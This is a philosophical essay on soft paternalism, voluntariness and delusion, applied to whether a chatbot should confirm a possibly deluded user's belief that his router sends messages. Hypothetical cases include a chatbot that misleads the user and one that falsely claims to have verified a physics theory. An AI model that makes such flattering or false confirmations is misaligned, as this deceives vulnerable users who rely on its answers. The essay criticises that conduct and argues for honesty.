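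The man at breakfast who mistakes arsenic for salt is ignorant, but there is nothing wrong with his mind. He wants salted eggs, it is reasonable to expect salt in a salt shaker, and he acts sensibly on that belief. If someone tells him the shaker contains arsenic and he believes them, he will almost certainly put it down of his own accord.

The drunk man at the stream may also falsely believe that the water is shallow, but correcting him might not help. He may not understand the warning, or he may repeat it and still jump, unable to connect the stream's depth with his own chances of drowning. Somebody has to keep him away from the water until he sobers up. Other impairments last much longer, and some are permanent.

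Interference with an ignorant person can therefore end as soon as he understands, but if he is impaired it can last as long as the impairment does. Calling someone impaired thus claims far more power over him, and people who want that power have a motive to treat disagreement as a symptom. Feinberg describes a safeguard in the legal doctrine of *parens patriae*, under which the state acts as guardian of people who can't look after themselves. The doctrine allows forced psychiatric treatment only for people who are incapable of deciding whether to seek it, and even then officials must decide as the person would if he were of sound mind.

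In practice the two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. Feinberg discusses a man who wants to take heroin, which is legal in his example. If the man thinks it isn't addictive, he is ignorant, and somebody can tell him. If he thinks he can settle on a steady dose, as people do with caffeine, he is probably ignorant in a subtler way. But he might know all the facts and have only a "dim cognitive awareness" of them, without any feeling for what they would mean in his own life. Feinberg suggests that he talk to advanced addicts. If he still wants the drug once he really appreciates the danger, his choice is voluntary, even by the high standard that irreversible harm calls for.

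It isn't obvious whether a man who knows the facts but doesn't feel their weight is ignorant or impaired. If a more vivid account would make him feel it, he seems to have been ignorant. If nothing would, he may be impaired. The natural way to find out is to give him that account and see how he responds, but this doesn't always settle the matter, because he may understand perfectly and care about different things.

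### Foolish choices that are still voluntary

Soft paternalism is supposed to leave people alone when they understand a risk perfectly but care about different things than others do. Feinberg names five considerations that bear on whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how likely the risky act is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters to the person, and whether a safer route would do as well. Outsiders can often assess the other four, but they are badly placed to judge how much the goal matters to the person, such as how much someone cares about climbing Everest or whether writing a novel is worth two years without an income to them. When outsiders call the risk unreasonable, they may only be replacing the person's judgment of how much the goal matters with their own.

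Feinberg finds it unreasonable to drive without a seat belt, but he notes that thousands of eminently rational people disagree, and he regards the choice as theirs. He reserves "irrational", in its strict sense, for gross failures of thought, such as acting on grotesque delusions or choosing means that couldn't possibly serve one's ends. We can blame an unreasonable person for choosing badly, but someone who is irrational in this sense is not responsible in the same way. Feinberg says that an insane person's actions can be neither wise nor foolish.

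Some people are rash on principle, like Arneson's driver on the foggy road, and Feinberg accepts that they choose voluntarily. He describes adventurers who would rather have a short, exciting life than a long, careful one, and who don't regret their choice when they face the consequences. He also quotes Arneson's example of Heathcliff, the hero of *Wuthering Heights*, who would no doubt think more clearly if a therapist forcibly rid him of his passion for Catherine Earnshaw, though few readers would take that as a reason to do it.

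Feinberg's doctrine depends on some people voluntarily taking unreasonable risks, because those are the only risks that hard and soft paternalists disagree about. If every unreasonable choice counted as non-voluntary, soft paternalists would stop the same people as hard paternalists. The right to run one's own life would then protect only choices that sensible observers already approve of, which rarely need protecting.

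Feinberg limits the reasons for requiring a choice to be more voluntary. An observer may require this because the harm is grave, but not because he thinks the goal isn't worth the risk, since he would then be imposing his own values. A safer way to reach the same goal matters only if the person doesn't know about it. If he does, he may still choose the dangerous way without explaining why, unless his preference is so bizarre that it raises a suspicion of insanity.

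### Pope's charge that Feinberg stretches the term

Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, repeats the charge from his dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), that Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover hard restrictions. The dissertation sets out seven conditions under which he thinks hard paternalism is justified, but he wants people who defend restrictions on hard paternalist grounds to say so, so that others can criticise those grounds. In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), he warns that writers who blur the two kinds may endorse a policy as soft, and so morally uncontroversial, when it is hard and needs a different justification.

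Laws that require people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season show why the charge is plausible. Arneson illustrates the kind of defence Feinberg offers for them. Without such a law, some people would go out in brown without thinking about the hunters. They wouldn't be taking the risk voluntarily, so the law protects them, and the burden on people who knowingly accept the risk is a by-product. The law also saves public hospitals money and spares hunters the misery of having shot someone. Arneson then imagines a case in which these reasons don't apply, because everyone in the woods knows the danger, those who wear brown must carry insurance, and the hunters wouldn't be distressed by an accident. He still finds the law obviously sensible because it keeps reckless people from being shot, and he thinks this was the most important reason from the start.

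Arneson also sees that Feinberg's treatment of ignorance can permit a lot of interference. A false belief can shape what a person wants for its own sake, as well as how he pursues it. If the desire would disappear once he learned the truth, Feinberg's rule seems to allow others to restrain him until they have corrected the belief.

Feinberg lets people proceed once they know the facts, and that reply applies here too. If everyone in Arneson's woods knows the danger, a consistent soft paternalist has to give up the red-clothing law. That position may be unpopular, but it isn't hard paternalism in disguise. The heroin user who has talked to the addicts and still wants the drug may take it, which a hard paternalist would be unlikely to accept. A soft paternalist can also honestly support a law that protects people who haven't noticed a danger, even if it burdens people who have, provided there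 are enough people who haven't noticed. Whether there are enough is a factual question that can be investigated.

Pope seems right about one part of the account. If a choice is well informed only when the person has taken its dangers to heart, very few people who smoke or ride motorcycles are well informed. Anyone who applied this standard widely could restrict nearly everything dangerous and call it soft paternalism. Feinberg limits this somewhat by reserving the higher standard for grave and irreversible harms, but disputes about paternalism are usually about those harms.

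### Drawing the line without judging the choice

In *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, Hanna (2018) assesses Feinberg's and several other ways of distinguishing hard from soft paternalism. He concludes that the distinction is "surprisingly difficult to draw in a satisfying way", although most antipaternalist views depend on it. One difficulty is that soft paternalists are supposed to judge how a person chooses without judging whether he has chosen well, and it isn't clear that they can do this when they assess either ignorance or impairment.

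Everyone who makes a decision is ignorant of something, so we have to decide which gaps matter. One test is whether a missing fact would have changed the person's mind, but that depends a good deal on how he learns it. A man who would throw away a leaflet about heart disease might give up bacon after a day on a cardiac ward. If we say that he isn't properly informed until he has spent the day there, we seem to have picked the ward because it leads to the choice we favour. Nobody insists that a man who has given up bacon should first be reminded how much he enjoyed it. Some people also prefer not to know. A climber who refuses to hear the accident figures because they would spoil the climb is missing a fact that might have stopped her, but her ignorance is part of what she has chosen.

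The defender's best reply is that the person's own aims determine which facts matter. The man at breakfast wants salt and is about to eat arsenic, so he is making a mistake whatever we think of salted eggs. The defender can then consider what people do when told the facts plainly, rather than what they might do after ideal instruction. The climber's refusal of information is a choice like any other. This is a good reply, but a soft paternalist who gives it has to relax the standard Feinberg sets for the heroin user.

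Impairment is hard to assess because tiredness, love, grief and low spirits all affect judgement, and we seldom mention them when things turn out well. When friends say that a man was out of his mind to marry after three weeks, they usually say it after the divorce. Feinberg evidently thinks that a depressed person can sometimes decide voluntarily to end their life, and that neurotic people can marry or choose a profession voluntarily. But if depression impairs some choices and not others, we may be tempted to decide which are impaired by looking at the choices themselves. Feinberg comes close to doing this when he says that old patients in terrible pain from incurable illnesses might be allowed to choose death by a much lower standard of voluntariness than depressed young people. His reason is that death may do the old patients less harm, which is close to saying that they are choosing more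 sensibly.

A defender can answer that severe impairment has other signs. An observer can see that a man is too drunk to finish a sentence, or to remember what he was told a minute ago, before learning what he plans to do, and the man would be just as impaired if he only planned to go home to bed. As for the old patients, the defender can distinguish how much someone stands to lose from what that person ought to do. A doctor may believe that death would be a smaller loss to a patient of ninety than to one of twenty, and still hope that the older patient decides to live.

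These replies work well for the man with the arsenic and the man who can barely stand, but less well for moods, infatuations and obsessions, where an observer may have little evidence except the choice itself and how poorly it fits the rest of the person's life. In such cases soft paternalists will probably rely to some extent on their own view of what is sensible, even if they don't mean to. That is a good reason for them to prefer a warning or a short delay to anything more forceful.

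### Errors by a person's own standards

If observers can't avoid evaluating a choice, they could at least evaluate it by the values of the person who makes it. Ben-Moshe develops this idea in *Internal and External Paternalism* by comparing two patients. One is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood on religious grounds. A doctor gives him blood anyway because society regards such beliefs as mistaken. The other, Mr R., is a forty-two-year-old rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks to be taken off his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had considered just such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request, arguing that he isn't himself.

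The doctor and the intern would both overrule a patient for his own good, but they judge his choice by different values. The doctor uses other people's values, which Ben-Moshe calls external paternalism. The intern uses Mr R.'s own values, which is internal paternalism. Those may be the values he has long held most deeply, his "true self", or the ones he would hold if he were more imaginative or more consistent, his "ideal self". Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over, rather than through a conversion or a head injury. Paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard is the person's own and he could come to accept it in this way. Ben-Moshe suggests that such paternalism could count as soft, in a slightly wider sense than usual, because it too protects people from choices that are not fully their own.

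The proposal works well for the man at breakfast, who wants salt and so is mistaken by his own standard. But it would also class as soft much interference that Feinberg rejects. A smoker may believe that he ought to stop and still light another cigarette. His ideal self would presumably not smoke it, and he would admit this, so taking the cigarette away could be soft paternalism by Ben-Moshe's wider definition. Feinberg thinks that weak-willed acts like this may be fully voluntary. Coercing the smoker would infringe his autonomy, unless he had asked for it in advance, as Odysseus asked his crew to tie him to the mast. People who run their own lives quite often act against their own better judgement, and it would be odd if they lost authority over their lives each time they did.

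The ideal self raises another problem. Ben-Moshe imagines a Jehovah's Witness who says that he most values obeying God, even if it means dying, and also that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Ben-Moshe thinks this inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the man's refusal of blood is fully autonomous. Perhaps it is, but people facing hard decisions usually want incompatible things, and refusing may be how he settles which he wants more. Soft paternalists like Feinberg also can't let values that a person doesn't yet hold override the ones he has. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough now, a soft paternalist can't appeal to what they will think at sixty.

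A defender of Feinberg can still use the true self as evidence. What Mr R. once told his wife, and the fact that the accident was only days ago, are good reasons to wonder whether his request comes from shock. Because death is irreversible, Feinberg's rule would let the doctors wait and ask him again. Ben-Moshe gives much the same practical advice. If Mr R. still prefers to die after talking it through over an extended period, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. (Mr R. also knows things about paralysis now that he could only imagine two years ago.) But Feinberg would say that the doctors are using the wait to find out whether the choice is voluntary, whereas Ben-Moshe would say that they may already be protecting values that Mr R. has lost sight of.

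The second description depends on knowing more about Mr R., and Ben-Moshe acknowledges that it could easily be wrong. It is often unclear who a person truly is, deep commitments can change, and a paternalist may mistake his own values for the patient's. Doctors should therefore act on this ground only if they, or others such as the people who speak for the patient, know him quite well and discuss the matter with him at length. Someone who has met him once, and knows only what he says about himself, would do better to ask whether he understands what he is doing.

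## Which of a deluded user's choices is non-voluntary

Feinberg's test applies to choices, and a belief may not be a choice. The man with the router chose to write to the chatbot, and he seems to have chosen to stop his medicine, but it is less clear that he chose to believe in the messages. If nobody chooses their beliefs, then calling this belief non-voluntary doesn't distinguish it from his other beliefs, such as his belief that he owns a router.

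### Whether anyone can choose a belief

Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can, at least sometimes, believe things at will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), many philosophers take the question to be about direct control, the ability to do something "just like that", the way most of us can picture a pine tree. Most contemporary authors deny that we have such control over belief. The philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500 million. Alston didn't think he could, and he very much doubted that anyone else could.

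His test suggests only that human minds happen not to work this way. Bernard Williams argued that no mind could work this way. To believe something is to take it to be true, but a person who could believe at will could acquire a belief whether or not it was true. She would know she had this power, so she could find herself with a belief she regarded as false, which makes no sense. Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary people, the Credamites, who can occasionally will themselves into a belief but immediately forget having done so. A Credamite never finds herself believing something she thinks is false, so Williams hasn't shown that believing at will is impossible. Bennett still thought human belief is involuntary, but his own explanations of why didn't satisfy him.

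Voluntarists have a stronger case when the evidence is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carl Ginet's example of someone who, fifty miles into a road trip, decides to believe that she locked the front door. Alston would say that she has only decided to act as if she had locked it, which everyone agrees people can do.

This disagreement matters less for the man with the router than it might seem, because Ginet's driver can choose what to believe only while the evidence seems to her to leave the question open. In variant B, where the man reasons normally and the chatbot has misled him, the question may have seemed open to him in the first week. By the time he writes, he finds his log convincing and can't simply decide not to. In variant A, where he is in a first psychotic episode, the question may never have seemed open to him.

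People have indirect control over what they believe, since they can choose what to read, whom to spend time with and which evidence to look for. The man in variant B chose to keep a log and to show it to a chatbot instead of an electrician, and a soft paternalist could ask how voluntary those choices were. But he didn't choose the belief by choosing to keep the log, even if keeping it contributed to the belief.

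John Locke argued that laws should demand only what subjects have the power to do. Since people can't directly control what they believe, a ruler can't sensibly command them to believe the state religion. Feinberg's rule fits this argument well, because if holding a belief isn't a choice, there is no choice to prevent. A soft paternalist therefore has to look at what a person does with his belief. It doesn't follow that other people may change the belief however they like. Forcibly drugging a man to change his mind interferes with him, however he came to believe what he does.

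### Believing, talking, asking and acting

The man believes in the messages, talks about them, asks the chatbot to confirm them, and plans to stop his medicine. Feinberg's test gives different results for these:

| | Variant A: a first psychotic episode | Variant B: normal reasoning, false information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding the belief | Not a choice | Not a choice, though he chose to keep the log |
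| Talking about it | Voluntary enough, because talk by itself usually risks little | Voluntary enough, for the same reason |
| Asking for confirmation | A choice, perhaps with a poor grasp of what a "yes" is worth | A choice that rests on a mistake about how reliable the chatbot is |
| Stopping the medicine | Non-voluntary through impairment, if the delusion is his reason | Non-voluntary through ignorance, if the false belief is his reason |

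Talking is the easiest choice to judge. If the user tells his sister about the messages, his illness may explain what he says, but he means to tell her and nothing terrible follows. His choice is voluntary enough for such low stakes, just as Feinberg's drunk man can choose a ham sandwich with a clouded mind. Talking to a chatbot for weeks could be riskier if the conversation strengthens the belief, but we would need evidence about how these beliefs form to know whether it does.

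Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, interviewed 83 deluded patients soon after admission to London hospitals and asked what they had done in the past month because of the delusion that mattered most to them. About 36% said it had stopped them from meeting friends, 15% from going to work, and 8% from taking medication. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when more is at stake, so the same delusion can leave some of these choices voluntary enough and make others non-voluntary. A man with a delusion about his neighbours wastes £40 if he buys a new router because of it, but if he sells his flat to get away from them, he may never be able to buy another.

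Some of these acts also harm other people. If a man empties a joint savings account or leaves his children, the people he harms may have a complaint against him even if his choice was fully voluntary. Feinberg's test for paternalism covers only whether others may protect the man from himself.

### From delusion to non-voluntary action

The table's last row depends on an argument that people often leave unstated:

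1. The man is stopping his medicine because he believes that the messages are real.
2. That belief is false, or he holds it in a way that evidence can't correct.
3. If he didn't believe it, he wouldn't stop.
4. So his decision to stop is substantially non-voluntary.

The argument doesn't require the delusion to force the man in variant A to do anything. In *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), Morse warns lawyers and psychiatrists against saying that delusions compel people to act. He compares a political terrorist who plants a bomb for her cause with a woman who plants one because she thinks it will magically bring peace on earth. Both act on their beliefs, and neither is under compulsion. Morse thinks that if we excuse the second woman, we do so because she is irrational. He is writing about criminal responsibility, which is a different question from Feinberg's, but his point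 also applies to the man in variant A, who has what seems to him a good reason to throw away his tablets and isn't struggling against an urge to do so.

**Whether the belief is his reason.** According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers agree that beliefs make people act when combined with the right desires. Delusions often don't have this effect. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that none of his patients who claimed to be generals had ever tried to behave like one. He called this double bookkeeping, because such patients seem to keep one set of books for the delusion and another for everyday life. Porcher's *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping* describes the most famous example, the German judge Daniel Paul Schreber, who believed that God was turning him into a woman in order to redeem the world. In a legal document, Schreber affirmed that his delusional system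 was an unshakeable certainty, but denied just as firmly that it gave him adequate motives for action. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* gives the example of a man who claims that the hospital nurses want to poison him but eats the food they bring.

Some philosophers conclude that patients who don't act on their delusions don't really believe them. Porcher argues that this doesn't follow, because a patient may believe a delusion but not act on it because he is depressed, has lost the drive to do much, or fears that acting on it will get him locked up. A soft paternalist doesn't have to settle whether the delusion is a belief, because a delusion that doesn't motivate an act can't be what makes that act non-voluntary.

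People can also act on delusions they doubt. Porcher quotes a patient who had always had some doubt about their strange ideas about microwaves and a brand of baked goods, but had acted for long periods as if the ideas were unquestionably true. So a chatbot can't infer from how certain a user sounds whether he will act on a delusion.

Many patients do act on their delusions. In Wessely and colleagues' sample, 60% reported at least one action based on their main delusion in the past month, and 20% reported three or more. A more recent study, *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia*, found that 61% had acted on delusions. Wessely and colleagues also found relatives or others who could describe what 59 of their London patients had done. A panel of clinicians judged from these accounts that about half had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion,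 and 77% on some delusion. These patients were all in hospital, and people are often admitted because of what they do, so the figures are probably too high for deluded people in general.

More troublingly, Wessely and colleagues found no association between the two kinds of report. One young woman believed that people were using occult powers to harm her and said she had done nothing about it. According to her parents, she had attacked them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and gone to the police. The researchers thought it "unknowable" whether a delusion had caused a given action, so they asked the panel only whether the action fitted the delusion.

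In the router message, too, the man doesn't say that his belief is the reason for his choice. He writes that his neighbours send him messages, and then that he is going to stop his antipsychotic. Most readers will assume the first explains the second, and they will often be right, but he may have wanted to stop for months because the tablets make him sleepy and fat.

The second premise includes two defects in a belief, falsity and resistance to evidence, because soft paternalists recognise that both ignorance and impairment can make a choice non-voluntary. The user's belief is false in variants A and B, which is enough for ignorance. In variant A, he also can't weigh the evidence against it.

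A delusion that happens to be true has only the second defect. Suppose a husband leaves his wife because of a delusion that she is unfaithful. If she is in fact unfaithful, he isn't ignorant of anything that matters to his decision. We might still call him impaired, since he would have left a faithful wife just as readily. But it is hard to see what a soft paternalist would be protecting him from, since many people with good evidence of infidelity would make the same choice.

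Resistance to evidence is also too common to show impairment by itself. A mother who refuses to believe that her son stole from her, whatever anyone shows her, may lend him money again, but few would say that her friends are entitled to take away her chequebook. The man in variant A differs from her because his reasoning is impaired, and the premise is more plausible if it refers to that impairment and not just to his stubbornness. The impairment needn't be constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on delusion that a person's conviction can fluctuate, so he may be able to discuss on Thursday what he couldn't discuss on Monday.

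**Whether he would otherwise choose differently.** If someone convinces the man in variant B that the chatbot misled him about the router, he may still decide that after so many good years he would like to try life without the drug. In that case his mistake wouldn't be the reason he stops taking it, and Feinberg wouldn't treat the mistake as making his choice less voluntary.

In variant A, it isn't clear whether we should imagine the user without this delusion or without the illness altogether. If he lost only this delusion, he might still stop the tablets because he thinks they are poisoned. If he were no longer ill, he wouldn't need the tablets and would be sensible to stop. It is more useful to compare his choice with the one he would make if he understood that he was ill. Most people would probably want treatment, but some patients who understand their illness well still dislike a drug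 enough to refuse it. We can't predict which he would choose from his diagnosis alone, because we would also need to know what he cares about.

In both variants, the belief that most directly leads him to stop taking the medicine is that he doesn't need it. The router belief supports this, since a man who is really receiving messages doesn't need treatment for thinking so. But he may have other reasons to think he doesn't need the medicine, and those could remain even if he gave up the router belief.

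### Choices the delusion doesn't touch

Even if every premise is true, the argument applies only to choices that depend on the delusion. The man in variant A may act as voluntarily as anyone else when he sells his car because he seldom drives it, or when he refuses to discuss his childhood with a chatbot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that the mere presence of a delusion indicates a lack of autonomy. The encyclopedia also raises the concern that people will dismiss everything a deluded person says, including what that person knows.

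In *Is acting on delusions autonomous?*, Schlimme (2013) argues that a person with delusions can be described as responsible, drawing on a case report and a close description of what it is like to act on a delusion. If he is right, people with delusions keep more agency than the four-step argument suggests. But being responsible for a choice doesn't make it so voluntary that others shouldn't intervene. A driver who misreads a map is responsible for the wrong turn, but would still want his passenger to warn him before he drove onto a flooded road.

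It can be hard to tell which of a person's choices a delusion affects. A man who thinks people are following him may give up his studies, his job and contact with his family, and have an ordinary-sounding explanation for each. But if the man with the router says he is moving house for a shorter commute, that could be the whole truth. Knowing that someone is deluded isn't enough to tell whether a particular choice is voluntary, so each choice needs its own assessment.

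### Asking as a way of checking

People often ask whether something is real because they aren't sure, so a deluded user's request for confirmation may be more than a symptom. In *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions*, an interview study, a woman called Sophie describes trying to walk on water. She tried it as an experiment when she was uncertain whether she was a demigod, and because it might be fun when she "knew" that she could do it. Both attempts would have looked the same to an observer. Other participants looked for evidence to prove their beliefs to themselves or to other people.

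"Please confirm that this is real" could likewise be a test or an attempt to recruit an ally. If it is a test, the man wants a "yes" only if it is true. Similarly, a woman might ask a pharmacist, "Please confirm that I can take these two together." If the pharmacist says yes to please her, he gives her the confirmation she literally requested but defeats her purpose in asking. Her request is entirely voluntary, and to take it seriously he has to check the medicines before answering.

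A soft paternalist therefore doesn't need to show that the man's request is non-voluntary. In variant B he would presumably be appalled to learn that the chatbot had agreed without grounds. Some deluded people would also welcome a "no". The patient with the ideas about microwaves said "I would much prefer to believe that I am delusional" than to accept that the magical events were real.

A false "yes" does the most damage while the person is still unsure. *Delusion Is Not a Bug* uses the term "premature coherence" for the danger that a chatbot can strengthen an interpretation before the person has had a chance to examine it. The paper's remedy is to protect people's capacity to stay uncertain long enough to think. This makes sense for Sophie during her experiments but offers her less once she "knew", because she had little uncertainty left to protect.

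Suppose instead that the man isn't checking anything and only wants company in his belief. He can want that voluntarily. But he will probably still treat the "yes" as further evidence, and in variant B he thinks that the chatbot has weighed his log and found something in it. That is a false belief about a fact that matters, so his reliance on the answer isn't well informed even though he asked for it freely. (A user who knows that the "yes" is worth nothing as evidence, like the novelist, isn't making this mistake.)

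### Vocation, discovery and grief

Some beliefs seem to satisfy the argument's premises, although most people would hesitate to call the resulting choices non-voluntary. For example, a thirty-year-old woman believes God has called her to an enclosed convent. She gives away her savings and will rarely see her family again. She does this only because of her belief, and nothing her brother says will shake it. If her brother is an atheist, he also thinks the belief is false.

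Feinberg contrasts self-mutilation by the mad with self-mutilation by religious devotees. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (*Legal Theory*, 2005) discusses this contrast while reassessing his case against paternalism, which the article's author finds less convincing than before. The contrast is hard to base on whether the beliefs are true, because soft paternalists would then have to decide which religions are true before they knew whom to restrain. Resistance to evidence doesn't separate the two groups either, since many believers take pride in keeping their faith despite contrary evidence.

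It is better to judge voluntariness by what the person understands about the act. A devotee may know exactly what he will lose and that most people think he is wrong, and be able to say why he accepts the loss. Someone in a psychotic state who cuts off a finger may not understand that the loss is permanent. Some devotees would fail this test and some people with a psychiatric diagnosis would pass it, so the contrast between the two groups is at most a presumption about typical cases.

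What the person understands also helps to explain why a shared belief seems different from a solitary one, even if the psychiatric exemption for culturally accepted beliefs is arbitrary. In the convent, the woman can learn about her choice from nuns who have lived with the same decision for decades. She will normally spend years there before she takes final vows, so the procedure already includes Feinberg's delay. A man who gives away his house because God spoke to him alone has no such procedure, which is a reason to ask him to wait but doesn't prove that he chose non-voluntarily.

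In the next example, an amateur physicist is sure that he has unified gravity with quantum theory, and he plans to leave his job to write it up. He is almost certainly wrong, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the belief that one is an "uncomprehended genius" among the delusions that may happen to be true. By the argument, his resignation appears to be non-voluntary, since he is resigning because of a false belief and would otherwise stay. But then most people who open a restaurant because they think it will succeed would also be acting non-voluntarily.

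Whether a user chooses voluntarily when he resigns to work on his physics theory depends on whether he understands that he is gambling. If he knows that nearly all such theories fail, has read a physicist's objections, and still wants to spend two years on the project, he is making a bad bet voluntarily. But if he thinks the theory is already established because a chatbot told him it had verified every step, he is mistaken about whether anyone has competently checked his work. A friend could correct that mistake without knowing any physics, and the user could then decide whether to resign.

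A widow feels her husband's presence in the kitchen in the evenings, talks to him and sometimes lays a place for him. She may believe that the dead survive, or she may know that he is gone and talk to him anyway. She need not be deluded in either case, and nothing she is doing puts her at risk, so a soft paternalist has no harmful choice to prevent. If she stops eating to join him, the harm is grave and irreversible, and those around her have reason to step in at least until they know whether the choice is voluntary. They still shouldn't assume that sensing his presence led her to stop eating, because grieving people sometimes stop eating without sensing anyone there.

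## Whether declining to agree interferes with the user

For soft paternalists, whether a choice is voluntary matters only when somebody wants to interfere with it. A friend who thinks your business plan is hopeless can tell you so without first showing that you are ignorant or ill. If a chatbot does no more than that friend when it declines to confirm the router story, it needs no paternalist justification, whether or not the man's choices are voluntary.

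### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person hasn't consented to it.
3. The first party does it only because they believe it will be good for the other person.

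The man with the router seems not to have consented to a "no", because he asked for a "yes" and never agreed to accept anything else. But if he was using the chatbot to check his belief, an honest "no" is one of the answers he asked for. In that case he did consent, and the lack of consent that paternalism requires is missing.

Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest. His clear cases include threats of force, lies, and withholding information the person has a right to. He adds two harder ones. In the first, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. Dworkin sees no interference, since the child had no legal claim to the money. In the second, a wife hides her own sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, can't take them. Dworkin leaves open whether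 she limits the husband's liberty.

Withholding agreement looks more like the inheritance case than the pills case, because nobody has a claim to another party's agreement. The pills would work whatever the wife thought of them, but a confirmation is useful to the man only if the chatbot has some basis for it. In variants A and B it has none, so the chatbot isn't withholding anything useful, even though it could easily say what the man wants to hear.

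Telling him how routers work does not interfere with him either. In an earlier article, also called *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin denied that laws requiring lenders to state their true interest rates are paternalistic. He thought it would be unreasonable to say that they reduce a borrower's liberty to apply for a loan without knowing the rate. It would be just as unreasonable to say that truthfully telling the man why the lights blink reduces his liberty to believe in the messages without knowing the cause.

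The motive condition depends on the developer's reasons, which may include protecting users, avoiding lawsuits and keeping the chatbot truthful. Read strictly, the word "only" in that condition would mean that anyone with a second reason isn't acting paternalistically, and Dworkin asks whether the word is too strong. Either way, merely declining to affirm the belief doesn't meet the interference condition, so it isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's analysis.

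### Distrust without interference

Some philosophers reject Dworkin's first condition, that paternalism must involve interference. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, repeats an example from Peter de Marneffe in which a government offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, hoping to make them happier. People can decline the offer without losing any options, but it still seems paternalistic. Cornell argues that this is because paternalism expresses the idea that the actor knows better, and that it is wrong in the way an insult is.

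*On the expressive theory of paternalism* distinguishes accounts like this from those that look at the effects on the person and those that look at the paternalist's motives. It finds hints of the expressive view in Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, and Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, builds on both. For Shiffrin, the paternalist tries to take over another person's agency, which is both an intrusion and an insult. Quong emphasises a negative judgement about the person's abilities, though the paternalist needn't think his own are any better. For example, a smoker can hide a friend's cigarettes because he thinks the friend has no willpower, while knowing that he has none himself. In Cholbi's version, the paternalist must consider the other person's judgement inferior in the matter at hand and act by putting his own judgement in its place.

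On this view an omission can be paternalistic. A woman who keeps bad news from her brother for his own good doesn't disturb his thinking, but she keeps quiet because she expects him to choose badly once he knows. Cholbi also holds that the wrong lies in the mistrust an act shows, not in what the actor feels. His account is therefore easier to apply to a chatbot, because we needn't settle whether a program can mistrust anyone.

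A refusal to agree shows distrust if it rests on a judgement about the man rather than about the router. "I don't think a router can do that" is a judgement about routers, and a telephone engineer who asked the same question would get the same answer. But if the developer trains the chatbot to look for signs of psychosis and to become vague when it finds them, the man gets a different answer because of a judgement about him. On a distrust account, this can be paternalistic even though nothing stops him from doing as he likes.

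Cholbi's account therefore favours open disagreement over tactful silence. Giving someone reasons shows at least a little confidence that he can weigh them. A developer who decides that the man can't cope with a plain answer, and has the chatbot talk around the subject, shows less confidence in him. Cholbi adds, following George Tsai, that people can also give reasons disrespectfully, for instance by flooding someone with them while pressing him to decide quickly. A chatbot would be pressuring the man in this way if it sent him twelve paragraphs on router firmware and then demanded that he promise to take his tablet tonight.

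Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, reports the objection that distrusting someone's judgement needn't be insulting, because everyone reasons poorly some of the time. In variant A the man does reason badly about the messages, and it is hard to see how acting on an accurate judgement could insult him. Cholbi answers that respect requires us to set aside some of what we know about a person's competence, as a judge sets aside hearsay. But if someone lacks even minimal competence, Cholbi thinks that stepping in is no longer paternalistic, though it still needs a justification. He concedes that it can be hard to tell whether a mentally ill person has reached that point.

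His answer is more convincing about choices than about beliefs. Respect may require a doctor to accept the man's decision about his medicine, but it can't require her to share his opinion of his neighbours. Cholbi limits his account to the powers people use to choose and act, and the man can use all of them while the chatbot disagrees with him. So a distrust account gives us reason to care how and why a chatbot declines to agree, but no reason to think it should agree.

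### What honesty requires

The best reason for declining is that lying is wrong, whether or not it would benefit the man. Dworkin defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, made so that the listener will believe it, or will at least believe that the speaker does. He argues that lying is wrong because it abuses assertion, whose function is to give evidence of what the speaker believes. Other considerations can outweigh this wrong, but they don't remove it. People disagree about whether a chatbot believes anything, but a developer who trained one to confirm whatever users suspect would know that its confirmations were worthless as evidence and that users would rely on them.

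Honesty gives a chatbot the same reason not to agree with the man in his first psychotic episode, the man whom the chatbot misled, and a bored teenager with the same question, so nobody has to diagnose the user before acting on it. Shiffrin gave a similar defense of courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A judge may refuse in order to avoid lending the court's power to one party's exploitation of another, and not to protect the weaker party from his own foolishness. Honesty likewise concerns what the speaker will take part in.

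An honest "no" from the chatbot also leaves the man free to go on believing in the messages, keep his log, ask his cousin or another chatbot, and stop taking his tablets. Mill, who opposed almost every kind of interference with adults, thought it proper to reason with people and even to plead with them.

How a chatbot handles harmless claims can show whether its developer is motivated by honesty. Suppose a user asks it to confirm that his grandmother invented the paper clip. Agreeing would do no harm, but a chatbot that is honest on principle still shouldn't agree without evidence. If a company's chatbot flatters people about their opinions and holds back only when they sound psychotic, the company can't easily say that its reason is honesty rather than protection. The restraint might still be right, but the company would have to defend it as protection or make the chatbot honest with everyone.

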